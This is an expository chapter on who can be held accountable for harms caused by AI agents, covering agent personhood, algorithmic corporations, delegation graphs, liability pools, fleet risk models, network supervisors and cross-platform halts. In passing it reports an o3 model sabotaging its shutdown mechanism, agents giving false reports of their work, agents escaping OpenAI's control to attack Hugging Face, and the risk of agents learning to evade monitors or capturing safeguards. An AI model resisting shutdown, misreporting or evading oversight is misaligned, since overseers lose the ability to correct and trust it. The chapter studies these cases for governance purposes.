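Because compensation alone may not change how agents behave, some legal scholars and computer scientists have proposed attaching duties or penalties to something closer to the behaviour itself: the single agent, the chain through which people and agents pass on a task, or a group of agents that the law treats as one. Most of them would still hold the deployer responsible as well.

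### Personhood for agents

Legal personhood does not require consciousness, since companies have had it for centuries. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. For example, an agent could own money and answer claims in court without having a vote. On this view, lawmakers can decide which duties would be useful to give an agent without settling what it really is.

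The main argument for treating the agent itself as the unit of accountability is that an agent may have no owner. Suppose someone sets up an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, and then dies. Years later the agent causes harm, and there is nobody to sue. Maritime law deals with a similar problem, because a shipowner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies. A claimant can therefore sue the ship itself, and if the owner does not appear, the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues would let courts seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software in much the same way.

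The comparison with ships fits an agent's money better than its software. A ship can't be copied and must eventually enter a port, whereas a copy of an agent may be running elsewhere before the court has finished with the original. Leibo and colleagues compare this to closing a company to escape its debts and opening a new one. Their remedies include identities that an agent cannot transfer and deposits that it loses if it breaks the rules. The companies that run the underlying language models could also refuse to serve an agent that a court has sanctioned.

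They sketch another design, in which an agent may operate only if it has a recognised supervisor, peers and organisation. If it caused harm, its supervisor would face extra monitoring and its peers might go on probation. A sanctioned agent would find it hard to start afresh, because somebody would have to vouch for it. This design suits agents that work together, but four competing firms have little reason to let their purchasing agents supervise one another.

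It would be simpler to require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues object that sponsors can die or hide, and that a sponsor might escape liability by saying it did not foresee what the agent would do. The foresight objection is weaker than it looks, since US law already treats an agent's purchases as the firm's own. Missing sponsors are a real gap, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that would close it without granting agents personhood, by rejecting any agent whose ownership is unclear. If an agent later lost its owner, it would lose its authority when its credential expired, and every participating service would then refuse it.

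Neither scheme reaches an agent that never registers. For agents that do register, turning away those without owners is simpler than granting them personhood, and it also stops them. Personhood has an advantage when the agent has money that its victims could claim, or when people want an ownerless agent to keep operating. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that outlives its owner after becoming the trusted referee for a certain kind of dispute.

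### An agent that cannot pay

Many ownerless agents would have little money, and agents with owners might have none of their own. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that injured people could win judgments against AI defendants that they cannot collect, while the companies that profited from the AI escape liability. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) says this worry contributed to the rejection of the European Parliament's 2017 proposal for "electronic persons", and proposes giving legal agency to the company that operates the AI instead. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) summarises a proposal by Baeyaert for limited recognition in particular areas, with final liability remaining with people. Both proposals avoid shielding companies from liability, but an agent's personhood adds less when the agent itself bears less of that liability.

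Leibo and colleagues draw on Roman law for a model of how to fund claims against an agent. A slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with, and the owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. The modern equivalent would be a deposit or an insurance policy for each agent.

How well legal personhood for agents protects victims depends on the size of the deposit and on whether it caps the claim. Suppose a statute made purchasing agents strictly liable for shortages, and each of the four agents was a legal person with a deposit of €10,000. If the deposits capped the claim, the hospital, which paid €80,000 extra to buy its units elsewhere, would collect €40,000. If the firms were liable instead, it would collect the full amount. The cap would also weaken deterrence, because each agent would risk €10,000, while its firm would have risked €20,000. If the firms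 had to cover the rest, the hospital would lose nothing, but personhood would add little beyond a convenient first payment.

A registered agent therefore passes the test of identification and, up to the value of its deposit, the test of consequences. It could also pass the test of conduct if it could give a useful account of what it did or change its behaviour in response to criticism.

### Agents that explain themselves

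Cranefield and Oren want agents to take part in accountability both by giving accounts and by demanding them. An agent that may have to explain itself must decide in advance which records to keep, and when questioned, it can point out mitigating circumstances. The party asking must decide when to ask and what should follow, which could be a penalty or a better plan for next time.

In the hospital example, the hospital's purchasing agent could question the other four as soon as the supplier ran out. Each would reply that it saw the scarcity signal and ordered 30 units. The hospital's agent could point out that the four orders together exceeded the supplier's stock and propose that each agent order at most 20 units in future, which would leave 20 for the hospital. This could all happen within minutes, much faster than a court could act.

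The technical part is plausible, but the four agents have no duty to answer the hospital, and their firms may not want to reveal how they manage their stock or to risk trouble with competition law by agreeing on a common limit.

The effect of accountability depends heavily on whom an agent answers to. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into the goals it must answer for. A purchasing agent that answers only to its own firm, and only for running out of stock, has good reason to order 30 units. More accountability of this kind could leave the hospital worse off.

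An agent's account may also be false, as some agents' reports in *Agents of Chaos* were, so whoever asked for it would need to check it against a log.

### What counts as one agent

Before a court can penalise or question an agent, it has to know where one agent ends and the next begins. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate the difficulty in *How to Count AIs* with a story set in 2030. A user lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7 and sends out small Qwen agents, which ask a mapping service called MeshBoost for help. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. An agent calling itself a build of Claude approved the route, but nobody claims it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

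This story has no obvious number of agents. Claude and its copies could be eighteen agents, because each has its own task and memory, or one, because they began as identical software. Agents from different companies may cooperate so closely that they behave like one. A vendor may replace an agent's model, instructions and memory piece by piece until nothing of the original is left. If someone copies an agent and its memory, either of the resulting agents could count as the original. Observing agents' behaviour does not settle these questions, since two agents can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

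Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks the law might have. The first is to hold a person responsible for each action, which only requires linking the action to that person. They call this thin identity. The second is to influence the agents directly, which requires identifying units with stable and coherent goals. They call this thick identity. Without it, a penalty may fall on something the wrongdoer has no reason to protect. For example, if Anna always takes the blame for what her identical twin Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if both are happy as long as either succeeds, the law has to punish both.

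Some evidence suggests that models respond to such differences. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when they were told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend concern for themselves to their copies, but the models may simply have reacted to more dramatic wording.

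Suppose one vendor had sold the same agent to all four purchasing firms. There are four agents if we count by goals, because each tries to stock a different firm. This count suits deterrence, since a fine for one gives the other three no direct reason to order less. But all four run the same software, which the vendor could correct with a single update, so for correction it makes more sense to count them as one. A law that used the same count for every purpose would therefore do badly at either deterrence or correction.

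### A company that agents run

Arbel and colleagues avoid counting agents by proposing to put them inside a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. People would own it, agents would run it, and it could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The idea has some precedent, since Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that govern themselves partly through software.

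The owner gives a managing agent a digital master key that it can use to issue narrower permissions to others. In the internet story, one copy of Claude could inspect but not change the network settings, and another could spend up to $100. A bank or trading partner would check each permission against a public register. Anything an agent does with a valid permission counts as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp cannot plead that a subordinate went beyond its job.

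This gives every action a human owner. Thick identity is supposed to develop without anyone planning it. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp holds both. If a manager gives broad permissions to an agent with different goals, the agent may spend the A-corp's money on those goals or break the law at the A-corp's expense. Sensible managers will therefore share control only with agents whose goals they trust, and A-corps with careless managers will go bankrupt. Each surviving A-corp should act like a single agent with coherent goals and respond to fines much as other companies do.

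The theory relies on agents managing their money carefully, and early attempts were not encouraging. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in 2025. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version did much better at Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. Agents have improved greatly since then, so this problem may not last. A more serious weakness is that bankruptcy removes only A-corps that lose money. Buying up scarce stock can be profitable, so competition would favour A-corps that did it unless the law made them pay for it.

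Arbel and colleagues would limit the liability of an A-corp's owners to what they had invested, as with ordinary companies. They argue that making owners pay for harms they could not practicably have prevented deters nothing, but the higher costs would still encourage owners to use agents less or not at all. Limited liability also leaves victims without full compensation if the A-corp has little money. Courts can sometimes make owners pay when they have given a company too little capital, and Arbel and colleagues want judges to be quick to do so with A-corps. They would also accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

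They do not expect enough people to register voluntarily. A pedestrian does not choose which company's agent runs into her, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. The law should therefore eventually require agents that act in public to belong to an A-corp, and require businesses to check that they do.

An A-corp does better on the three tests than an agent with a small deposit. A forum can find it on a register, the A-corp can change its managers or their permissions, and it has assets to lose. But making each agent an A-corp would not prevent the shortage in the hospital example. Four A-corps, each with a coherent goal, would still each place a properly authorised order for 30 units. The shortage results from the combined orders, whereas the incentives that Arbel and colleagues describe mainly produce coherence within each A-corp. A single A-corp could run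 all four agents and cap their total orders, but four competitors would then be buying through a joint company, which competition authorities would want to examine.

### Following a task from hand to hand

An agent that delegates part of a task passes on some of its authority, but that does not have to reduce anyone's responsibility. Under the A-corp scheme, permissions narrow with each handover while the A-corp remains responsible for everything. This rule makes sense for delegation chains in general, because otherwise a company could shed liability by adding another agent to the chain.

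For the rule to work, each helper needs a link to whoever started the chain. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity layer for agents in China in which a person proves their identity once and then deliberately links each agent to it. Helpers that use the same tool server as their parent agent automatically inherit the parent's link, so nobody has to register each short-lived helper. An inherited link leads back to the right person but does not show which helper made a mistake, so Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identifier for every running copy of an agent.

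They also suggest deciding in advance who will answer for what. One person could own the system, another approve certain actions, and a third be in charge of a safeguard. The organisation would then not have to find a single decisive actor after something went wrong. This is easy to arrange inside a company and possible among partners with a contract, but strangers in an open network have no opportunity to assign such roles.

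When the parties have agreed nothing beforehand, a court has to reconstruct the chain. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, offer a method for doing so without making agents into legal persons, which Idaho and Utah expressly forbid. They treat an agent's features as evidence about the people behind it and ask three questions:

1. What was the agent built or told to pursue? This stands in for human intent.
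2. What harm could it predict? This stands in for foresight.
3. What safeguards did it have? These show how much care people took.

The court then draws a graph of the people, companies and agents involved. Each arrow shows who influenced whom and how, and the court gives it a heavy, moderate or light weight according to the three answers.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot starts several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Suppose the developer had rewarded speed above legal compliance, CreatorBot had logged a warning of probable infringement, and the only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites. The arrow from the developer to CreatorBot is then heavy. The arrow from the user is light, because the request was innocent and the system never mentioned the ScraperBots. It would be heavy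 if the user had told CreatorBot to get around a competitor's access restrictions. The ScraperBots bear no responsibility and only link the human choices to the harm.

The method can handle several deployers if they have something in common. Mukherjee and Chang apply it to RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. Because the landlords all used the same company's software, a court could examine that company's design choices. According to the US government, the landlords supplied confidential data and the software was designed to keep them following its recommendations. A court found it plausible that handing over pricing in this way amounted to an unlawful agreement, and 27 landlords later agreed to settlements worth $141.8 million.

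The four purchasing agents have no such centre. When their orders affect the feed and the feed affects their next orders, there is no first link from which to trace responsibility. Mukherjee and Chang allow two-way arrows, so their graph can show this loop. But the weights depend on somebody's fault, and a loop can cause harm even when every link in it is reasonable. They accept that their method finds nobody at fault if the emergent behaviour was unforeseeable and no poor safeguard made it possible, which protects careful developers but leaves the victim with the loss.

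The method might still help the hospital prove what a firm should have known. Suppose one agent wrote in its log that other buyers would probably raise their orders too, so it should buy first. Mukherjee and Chang would treat the people behind the agent as knowing what it had predicted. It would then be hard for the firm to claim that it had put the chance of its competitors raising their orders at 5%. The hospital would still have to show that the firm had a duty to leave stock for others.

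Mukherjee and Chang concede that their usual triangle of developer, user and agent is too small for platforms like Moltbook, where an agent may pick up a harmful strategy from thousands of others. They would widen the graph to include the platform's operator and the influence of the community. But a chain or graph has no assets and cannot answer questions, so it passes the three tests for a unit of accountability only through the people and companies in it.

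### Groups that act as one

Combining agents from different developers can make a group more accurate. *The Wealth of Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding an agent that scored only 19% on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, raised an existing group's accuracy from 40% to 53%. The paper also warns that accountability becomes harder when some participants cannot be trusted. A group that can succeed where its members fail may also make mistakes that cannot be attributed to any single member.

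In their book *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner propose a different liability rule for each of three situations.

| Situation | What the law treats as the unit | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| An agent makes decisions on someone's behalf | The agent, as an assistant | The person or company it assists |
| People and machines decide together, and nobody can separate their contributions | The association of people and machines | The enterprise as a whole |
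| Many interconnected systems affect one another in ways nobody can trace | The crowd, as a pool of risk | A collective fund |

This approach is more flexible than choosing one unit for all AI, and it gives agents only as much legal status as each rule requires. The rule for assistants resembles an employer's liability for its staff. It would not help the hospital, because no purchasing agent made a wrongful decision. The rule for associations is useful if a human buyer and an agent worked out an order together, since the court would not have to decide whose idea it was. But this rule only treats a firm and its own agent as one unit, so it would not cover the firm's three competitors.

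The rule for crowds fits the shortage much better, at least when the agents react to one another through the feed. If each of the four agents instead places its order independently in response to a news report, they are not interconnected in any obvious sense, yet the hospital loses the same 20 units. Its right to compensation would depend on what had triggered each order, which no one could establish without detailed logs. A legislature could avoid this by defining the pool as everyone who uses an agent to buy the product. The boundary would be somewhat arbitrary, but every firm would know in advance whether it was included.

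Drawing a boundary in advance also helps when a combined system no longer exists by the time anyone wants to investigate it. The four agents affected one another only while the stock was running out. By the next morning, one firm may have changed vendors and another may have switched its agent off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also stopped working together, but OpenAI could still explain what had happened. When agents have different owners, each owner can explain only its own part.

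A pool can therefore pass the tests of identification and consequences, because a law can define its members and make them pay. It fails the test of conduct, because the fund's manager can explain how the fund spends its money but not why the agents ordered so much, and cannot change the agents' instructions.

### Sorting agents by owner and risk

Some agents have an accountable owner and others do not, so a regulator could treat the two groups differently from the start. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a scheme by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They borrow from medieval English law, which distinguished between safe dogs, dangerous dogs, foxes and wolves.

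| | Someone can answer for the system | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranian": a city's advice chatbot. The owner corrects mistakes and compensates people. | "Fox": an open-source model that thousands of developers have modified. The law mostly tolerates it. |
| Higher risk | "Pit bull": a system that ranks emergency patients. The owner is liable and faces closer regulation. | "Wolf": a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents. Regulators keep it away from anything dangerous. |

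Weinstock would give high-risk agents digital "dog tags" that state their owner, permissions and capabilities. If nobody could trace an agent to a person, he would make the agent itself liable, as corporations are, backed by insurance pools or public funds. The deployer would thus remain the unit of accountability wherever one could be found, and only the remaining agents would be treated as legal persons. This is a better use of personhood than granting it to agents whose owners can pay.

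The article presents the Hugging Face breach as a version of the wolf problem, but the comparison does not quite fit. Although the agents had escaped OpenAI's control, OpenAI still owned them and could answer for them. In the scheme's terms, they were pit bulls that had got loose. The label "wolf" tends to conflate whether anyone controls an agent with whether anyone can answer for it.

The four purchasing agents all count as Pomeranians under this classification. Each has a known owner and performs a routine task, and none would have caused the shortage alone. The classification does not capture the danger because, like the AI Act, it assesses one system at a time. A regulator could instead ask what would happen if many agents of the same kind read the same feed. The regulator would need to know how many firms use such agents and how the agents respond to scarcity, and none of the four firms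 could provide that information.

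## The network, its infrastructure and its institutions as the unit

The main reason to assess the network itself is that someone who could watch the whole market would know how many firms use purchasing agents and how those agents react to scarcity. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) argues that analysts have to judge systemic effects at the level of the whole system. One of its scenarios is an electricity market in which trading agents follow one another and make prices swing.

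A court cannot fine a network, because a network has no assets and nobody to represent it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the law could treat a collective of agents like a company, which is liable as a single entity for what its employees do. But a company is registered and has a board and a bank account, while the four purchasing firms share only a supplier and a feed. If researchers measure a network and find that it is dangerous, some other body has to act on that finding and be held accountable if it doesn't.

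### Mapping who influences whom

An interaction graph shows which agents send messages, money or tasks to which others. Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want to use such graphs to find groups of agents that can do more together than any member can alone. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a fourth hands out the work and writes the report. They think human-level general intelligence could first appear spread across many specialised agents in this way. Developers might not notice, because each tests only its own agent.

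A monitor would look for clusters of agents that stay together and exchange a lot of information, especially if the cluster suddenly solves harder problems or gathers computing power. Tomašev and colleagues call such a cluster an "intelligence core". These clusters are hard to track over time because agents can be copies of one another, act through proxies, or disappear and start again. The available methods were designed for human social networks and would need to be extended.

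A graph of the messages between agents would have been very useful in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, so the graph should have had no links between them, and OpenAI had the messages needed to draw it.

In the hospital example, a graph of messages would show no lines between the four purchasing agents. Adding points for the public feed and the supplier would show that all four agents depend on the same two sources, but not what the agents do when the feed signals scarcity. A search for concentrated capability would also find nothing, since four very simple programs can empty the supplier's stock.

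Mapping the network also requires someone who can observe it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that when many people and organisations control the agents, there may be no single party that can see the state of the whole system. The operator of a shared platform can monitor activity on it, but open environments, as Reid and colleagues note, have no platform between the participants. Volunteers could pool their data, or statisticians could estimate the whole from a part, but both methods are at an early stage.

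### Agents that fail together

Bank supervisors have long worried about many firms making the same mistake at once. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply supervisors' methods to a "fleet" of agents that share an underlying model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

Their model starts with an agent's reach, which is the harm it could do if it used all its powers. Against this they set containment, the harm that controls could prevent or reverse in time:

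exposure = (share of reach in use × reach) − (share of controls working × containment)

Suppose a purchasing agent can order up to 30 units and the firm's staff can cancel up to 20 before delivery. The agent's exposure is the number of units it orders minus the number staff can cancel. On a quiet day it orders 10 and staff have time to cancel all 20, so its exposure is 10 − 20 = −10. In a shortage it orders 30 and staff are so busy that they can cancel only 5, so its exposure is 30 − 5 = 25. Four such agents have a combined exposure of 100 units, the supplier's entire stock. A test on a quiet day would miss this, because the agents order more in a shortage, when staff can cancel fewer orders.

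The second part of the model is the shared fault. Suppose each of four agents has a 10% chance of raising its order on a given day, and the hospital goes without if at least three do. The agents may act independently, always act together, or act independently except on the 5% of days when a shared fault makes all of them raise their orders.

| | Independent agents | Shared fault on 5% of days | Always act together |
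|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one agent raises its order | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average extra units ordered per day | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that the hospital goes without | 0.4% | 5.1% | 10% |

A vendor that tested one agent would see 10% in every column. Average demand is also the same, but a shortage is about 27 times as likely when the agents always act together as when they are independent.

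With independent agents, a larger fleet makes the average loss per agent more predictable. Nagaraj and Lee prove that a shared fault limits this benefit. They look at the average loss per agent in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. As the fleet grows, this approaches

M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

Here M is each agent's loss when the shared fault strikes, p is the probability of that fault, and μ is the average loss from ordinary individual faults. For the worst 5% of cases, τ is 0.95, and the formula holds if p is no more than 5%. If M is 20 units, p is 1% and μ is 2 units, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 6 units per agent, compared with 2.2 across all cases. Adding a million agents would not reduce this worst-case average. Without the shared fault, it would fall to 2.

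Faults can also spread from one agent to the next through shared tools or access keys. If each agent has links to c others on average, and a fault crosses each link with probability q, what matters is β = c × q. When β is below 1, outbreaks die out. When it is above 1, an outbreak can reach a fraction S of a large fleet, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

With four links per agent and a 20% chance of transmission, β is 0.8 and the fault soon fades. At 40%, β is 1.6 and the fault can reach about 64% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into four isolated parts would limit an outbreak that starts in one part to about 16% of the fleet, but an attacker who starts one in every part can still reach about 64%.

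None of this requires agents to respond to one another, but those responses matter most for the hospital when orders affect the feed. If each agent adds half of the fleet's average increase to its own order, an initial increase of 10 units per agent grows to 20. Nagaraj and Lee also show that if agents copy one another more under stress, the fleet has a shared risk that does not average out, even if every agent runs on a different model.

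This result complicates their main policy advice, which is to limit dependence on any single model. Using several models would help against a shared fault but much less against a rush to buy. They also conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk of irreversible harm, but they assume that no review can catch the action in time. Purchases are easier to reverse, since a supplier can cancel an order until it ships. All the numbers in their model are illustrative, and they regard estimating real ones as the central open problem.

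### Dividing a systemic risk among firms

In a financial crisis, many banks may sell the same assets without any one bank's sales being decisive. Economists can still compare how much individual banks matter. Nagaraj and Lee describe CoVaR, which measures how large the system's losses could be if a particular bank were in distress. SRISK instead estimates how much capital a bank would lack if the whole market crashed. A bank's share is its shortfall divided by the total for all banks.

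Another standard method produces shares that always add up to the whole:

average total loss in the worst cases = sum of each firm's average loss in those same cases

Suppose a regulator has records of 100 scarcity alerts and picks out the five with the most extra orders. Firms A, B and C each ordered 20 extra units in all five. Firm D ordered extra units just as often over the year, but not in any of these five. A, B and C each have a share of one third, and D has none.

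Under this method, firms can't excuse themselves by saying that no single order made a difference. If all four firms raise their orders at once, none is responsible under the but-for test, but this method gives each a quarter share because each ordered 20 of the 80 extra units. It can do so because the calculation doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to blame. A firm that buys heavily at the wrong moment receives a share even if it had a good reason. The method is better suited to setting a levy or choosing which firms to inspect.

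It also needs a list of firms, comparable records of what they did at the same moments, an agreed measure of loss and enough bad events to calculate an average. Someone must have the power to demand the data and charge the firms. Supervisors have most of this for banks, which need licences and must report their accounts. International rules require the most systemically important banks to hold extra capital, starting at 1% of their risk-weighted assets. For agents in open environments, there isn't even a list of firms.

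Nagaraj and Lee add that agents have no equivalent of bank capital, because money set aside in advance cannot undo an irreversible action. A levy could cover the hospital's €80,000 bill for units from another supplier, but it would not help much if no other supplier had any.

### Correcting a network while it runs

An automatic supervisor might prevent some of the harm instead of dividing up the cost. In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, Alqithami (2025) tested one in simulations with up to 100 agents, which were programs that learned by trial and error. Alqithami reports that the supervisor prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of configurations.

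Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, an extended version, describes the method in more detail:

1. A tamper-evident ledger records what the agents do and what they send one another.
2. Statistical tests look for lasting changes that break rules written in advance, such as a ban on collusion or a limit on inequality.
3. The software estimates which agents' earlier actions led to the change and ranks them, using an approximation of the Shapley value.
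4. A supervisor changes the rewards of the highest-ranked agents, alters their decision rules or slows their connections.

The extended version covers 87,480 runs under 324 combinations of conditions, which differed in the number of agents, how much they could see and how many were hostile. The supervisor reduced the share of harmful interactions in 96% of the combinations. The median reduction was 11.9%, which would turn a share of 20% into about 17.6%. Overall welfare hardly changed, and the effects on inequality were mixed.

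The effect is consistent but modest. When one agent in ten was hostile, the software ranked the right agent first 97% of the time, but Alqithami had planted those agents, so there was a culprit to find. A theorem also guarantees that the long-run share of harmful interactions stays below 100% if interventions cost more than an attacker expects to gain, but a market in which 99% of interactions were harmful would still meet that guarantee.

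Alqithami's method assumes an observer with records from across the network and a supervisor that can change what the agents try to achieve. The records need not be complete, since the tests are meant to work even if a fifth of the events are missing or out of order. A company that owns all the agents could provide both the observer and the supervisor. The four purchasing firms would have to let an outsider change their agents' goals, and the supervisor could not change an agent whose owner refused.

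### Operators of shared infrastructure

Organisations that run the platforms where agents interact can provide some accountability without access to the agents themselves. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) names four things that a safe open network needs: common protocols, a way to register and find agents, checks on the tools and data they use, and governance of the whole network. Whoever provides one of these can usually see or do something that deployers cannot. For example, a marketplace operator can see every buyer's orders, a registry can withdraw a compromised tool from all its users, and an identity service can revoke a credential.

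Reid and colleagues distinguish between what deployers can enforce on their own agents, what applies only to those who join voluntarily, and what nobody can currently provide.

| Task | A deployer alone | A group with common rules | Missing in open environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Label its own agents | Check one another's credentials | An issuer that is widely trusted |
| Monitoring | Watch its own agents | Share incident reports and pool data | A view of the whole population |
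| Testing | Simulate other firms' agents | Test all members' agents together | A fixed set of agents to test |
| Reputation | Limit dealings with strangers | Share ratings | Ratings that resist fake identities |
| Stopping harm | Cap its own agents' actions and spending | Delay or suspend dealings among members | A halt across platforms |

The middle column is often enough if there is an operator. Suppose the four firms and the hospital all buy through one online marketplace, which holds every order for an hour before passing it to the supplier. The marketplace's operator would see that the firms had ordered 120 units and the hospital 20, when only 100 were in stock. It could ration the firms or reserve the hospital's 20 units. The operator would not need to know why the agents had raised their orders, and the firms would not have to show one another their plans. The operator of the public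 feed could also help by reporting how much stock is left instead of treating large orders as a sign of scarcity.

A marketplace can also change agents' incentives. Tomašev and colleagues propose charging agents for the burdens they place on others. In their example, an agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text pays a higher fee because it makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. A fee on unusually large orders during a shortage would work similarly. It would apply to every large order, so nobody would have to find the decisive one. However, a firm that badly wanted the stock could still pay the fee and place the order.

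An operator passes all three tests for accountability. A forum can identify it, it can explain and change its rules, and it has something to lose. A marketplace operator could reasonably be required to monitor total orders, report serious incidents, run joint tests and slow down dealings that have become dangerous. It would be unfair to make it guarantee every outcome, since it cannot foresee every combination of agents.

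The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes a similar rule on social networks and other online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services and submit to independent audits, and they can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The law is a useful model because it requires a named company to address collective effects. But a specialised marketplace for medical products would never have 45 million users, so a rule for agents would need a different threshold, such as a marketplace's share of the supply of an essential product.

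### A halt across platforms

Some harms spread across several platforms faster than people can respond. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues cite the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. An automatic five-second trading pause on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange helped the price of stock-index futures recover, but many individual shares kept falling on other exchanges.

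American stock exchanges now share a rule that normally halts trading on all of them for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, as happened four times in March 2020. The rule works because the exchanges are few, hold licences and answer to the same regulator, which approved it in advance.

Agents in open environments have no equivalent. Reid and colleagues say most of the pieces exist separately, including trading halts, procedures for restoring an earlier version of a registry, and teams that coordinate responses to cyberattacks. But no standards body has brought the operators together to combine them. It is also unclear whether an operator that triggered a wide halt would have legal protection against claims from the businesses it interrupted, so a cautious operator might wait for another to act first.

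A halt does not have to stop everything. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with higher fees or slower connections for the agents or markets involved, and pausing all non-essential activity only if that fails. For the hospital, it would be enough to pause large orders for one product at every supplier that stocks it. Pausing them at only one supplier might send the four agents to the next.

They also recommend keeping some triggers secret, because agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them. This makes sense for security but makes accountability harder, because a firm cannot easily challenge a halt if it does not know the rule. An independent auditor could check the secret triggers in advance, and the operator could explain its decision after the danger has passed.

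### Many centres of authority

Halts, audits and appeals need institutions to run them, but those institutions do not all have to belong to one authority. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom called an arrangement polycentric if several independent authorities govern the same domain. She showed that people who share a fishery, forest or irrigation system can often manage it without a central government or private owners. In Alanya, Turkey, fishermen who had fought over the best spots drew up a list of locations, assigned them by lot and moved along by one location each day. The rule was easy to enforce because each fisherman noticed at once if another boat was in his place.

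Ostrom found that successful arrangements tend to have clear membership, rules that suit local conditions, monitoring, penalties that start small and low-cost ways to settle disputes. Open networks of agents lack several of these. Membership is unclear, a cheat can return under another name, and the harm may fall on someone who never took part. The hospital would notice only that the supplier had run out, not that an agent was in the wrong place.

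Her conditions are easier to meet for a particular resource than across the whole internet. For example, a medical product may have only a few buyers, all known to the supplier. They could agree on a rule for rationing the product during shortages, include hospitals in the group and let the supplier enforce the rule. Competing firms might first need approval from a competition authority.

The voluntary standards that some agents adopt can be the start of a polycentric system, but Ostrom's cases also depended on monitoring and penalties. Tomašev and colleagues similarly point out that no single actor controls how far an economy of agents is separated from the ordinary economy, because this depends on everybody's choices together. One careful marketplace therefore cannot keep agents' mistakes from reaching everyone else if its neighbours let them through.

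### Sixteen institutions for agents

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) offers a checklist of what a society of agents would need. The checklist is based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons's argument that every lasting society must perform four functions. Ruan divides each function into four, which gives sixteen institutions.

| Parsons's function | In human societies | One of Ruan's four institutions for agents |
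|---|---|---|
| Adaptation: securing resources | The economy | Checks on the quality of agents' tools and skills |
| Goal attainment: pursuing common aims | Politics | A body that responds to incidents across the network |
| Integration: coordinating members and settling conflicts | Community and law | Appeals for wrongly punished agents |
| Latency: preserving values | Education and culture | Preparation for new agents before they join |

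To see how much of this already exists, Ruan examined public documentation about OpenClaw and the services around it, including Moltbook. He asked four yes-or-no questions about each of the sixteen institutions, covering whether it had the necessary infrastructure, operated, coordinated with the others, and rested on shared values. At most 19% of the 64 answers, or about 12, were yes. Judging borderline cases differently gave results from 17% to 30%.

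The figure is less exact than it sounds. Half of the 64 answers come from two questions, on coordination and on grounding in shared values, and Ruan found neither anywhere. More than a third of the other answers were positive. The method also gives a missing appeals process the same weight as a missing incentive to invent new services, although an appeals process seems much more important for accountability. An arrangement that exists but is not publicly documented counts as absent.

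Ruan calls the scheme an organising heuristic, not a testable claim. He says the case for it would be weaker if a network of agents with fewer than eight of the institutions stayed cooperative and aligned with human values. He also has a stake in the answer, since he works for the NetX Foundation, which has an interest in governance infrastructure for agents, and many of his proposals rely on blockchain identities and deposits. The gaps may still be real, and Reid and colleagues independently describe several of them. But 19% is best read as an inventory by one expert who is not neutral, not as a measure of how dangerous the network is.

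The checklist is most useful for finding tasks that technical proposals omit. For example, a design for identities and emergency halts may not specify who hears an appeal from a firm whose agent was stopped by mistake. Ruan argues that these institutions are easier to build while networks are still simple. Reid and colleagues agree that core infrastructure will be much easier to assemble now than after large populations of agents depend on something else.

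### Gatekeepers, outsiders and missing culprits

An organisation that can identify, monitor and stop other people's agents has a lot of power. A marketplace could slow down a competitor's agents and call it a safety measure, or use what it learns about buyers to sell its own products. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* points out that platforms have repeatedly turned their knowledge of people's identities into power over those people. Tomašev and colleagues add that anyone who captured the central infrastructure, including a group of agents, could disable its safeguards or use them as weapons.

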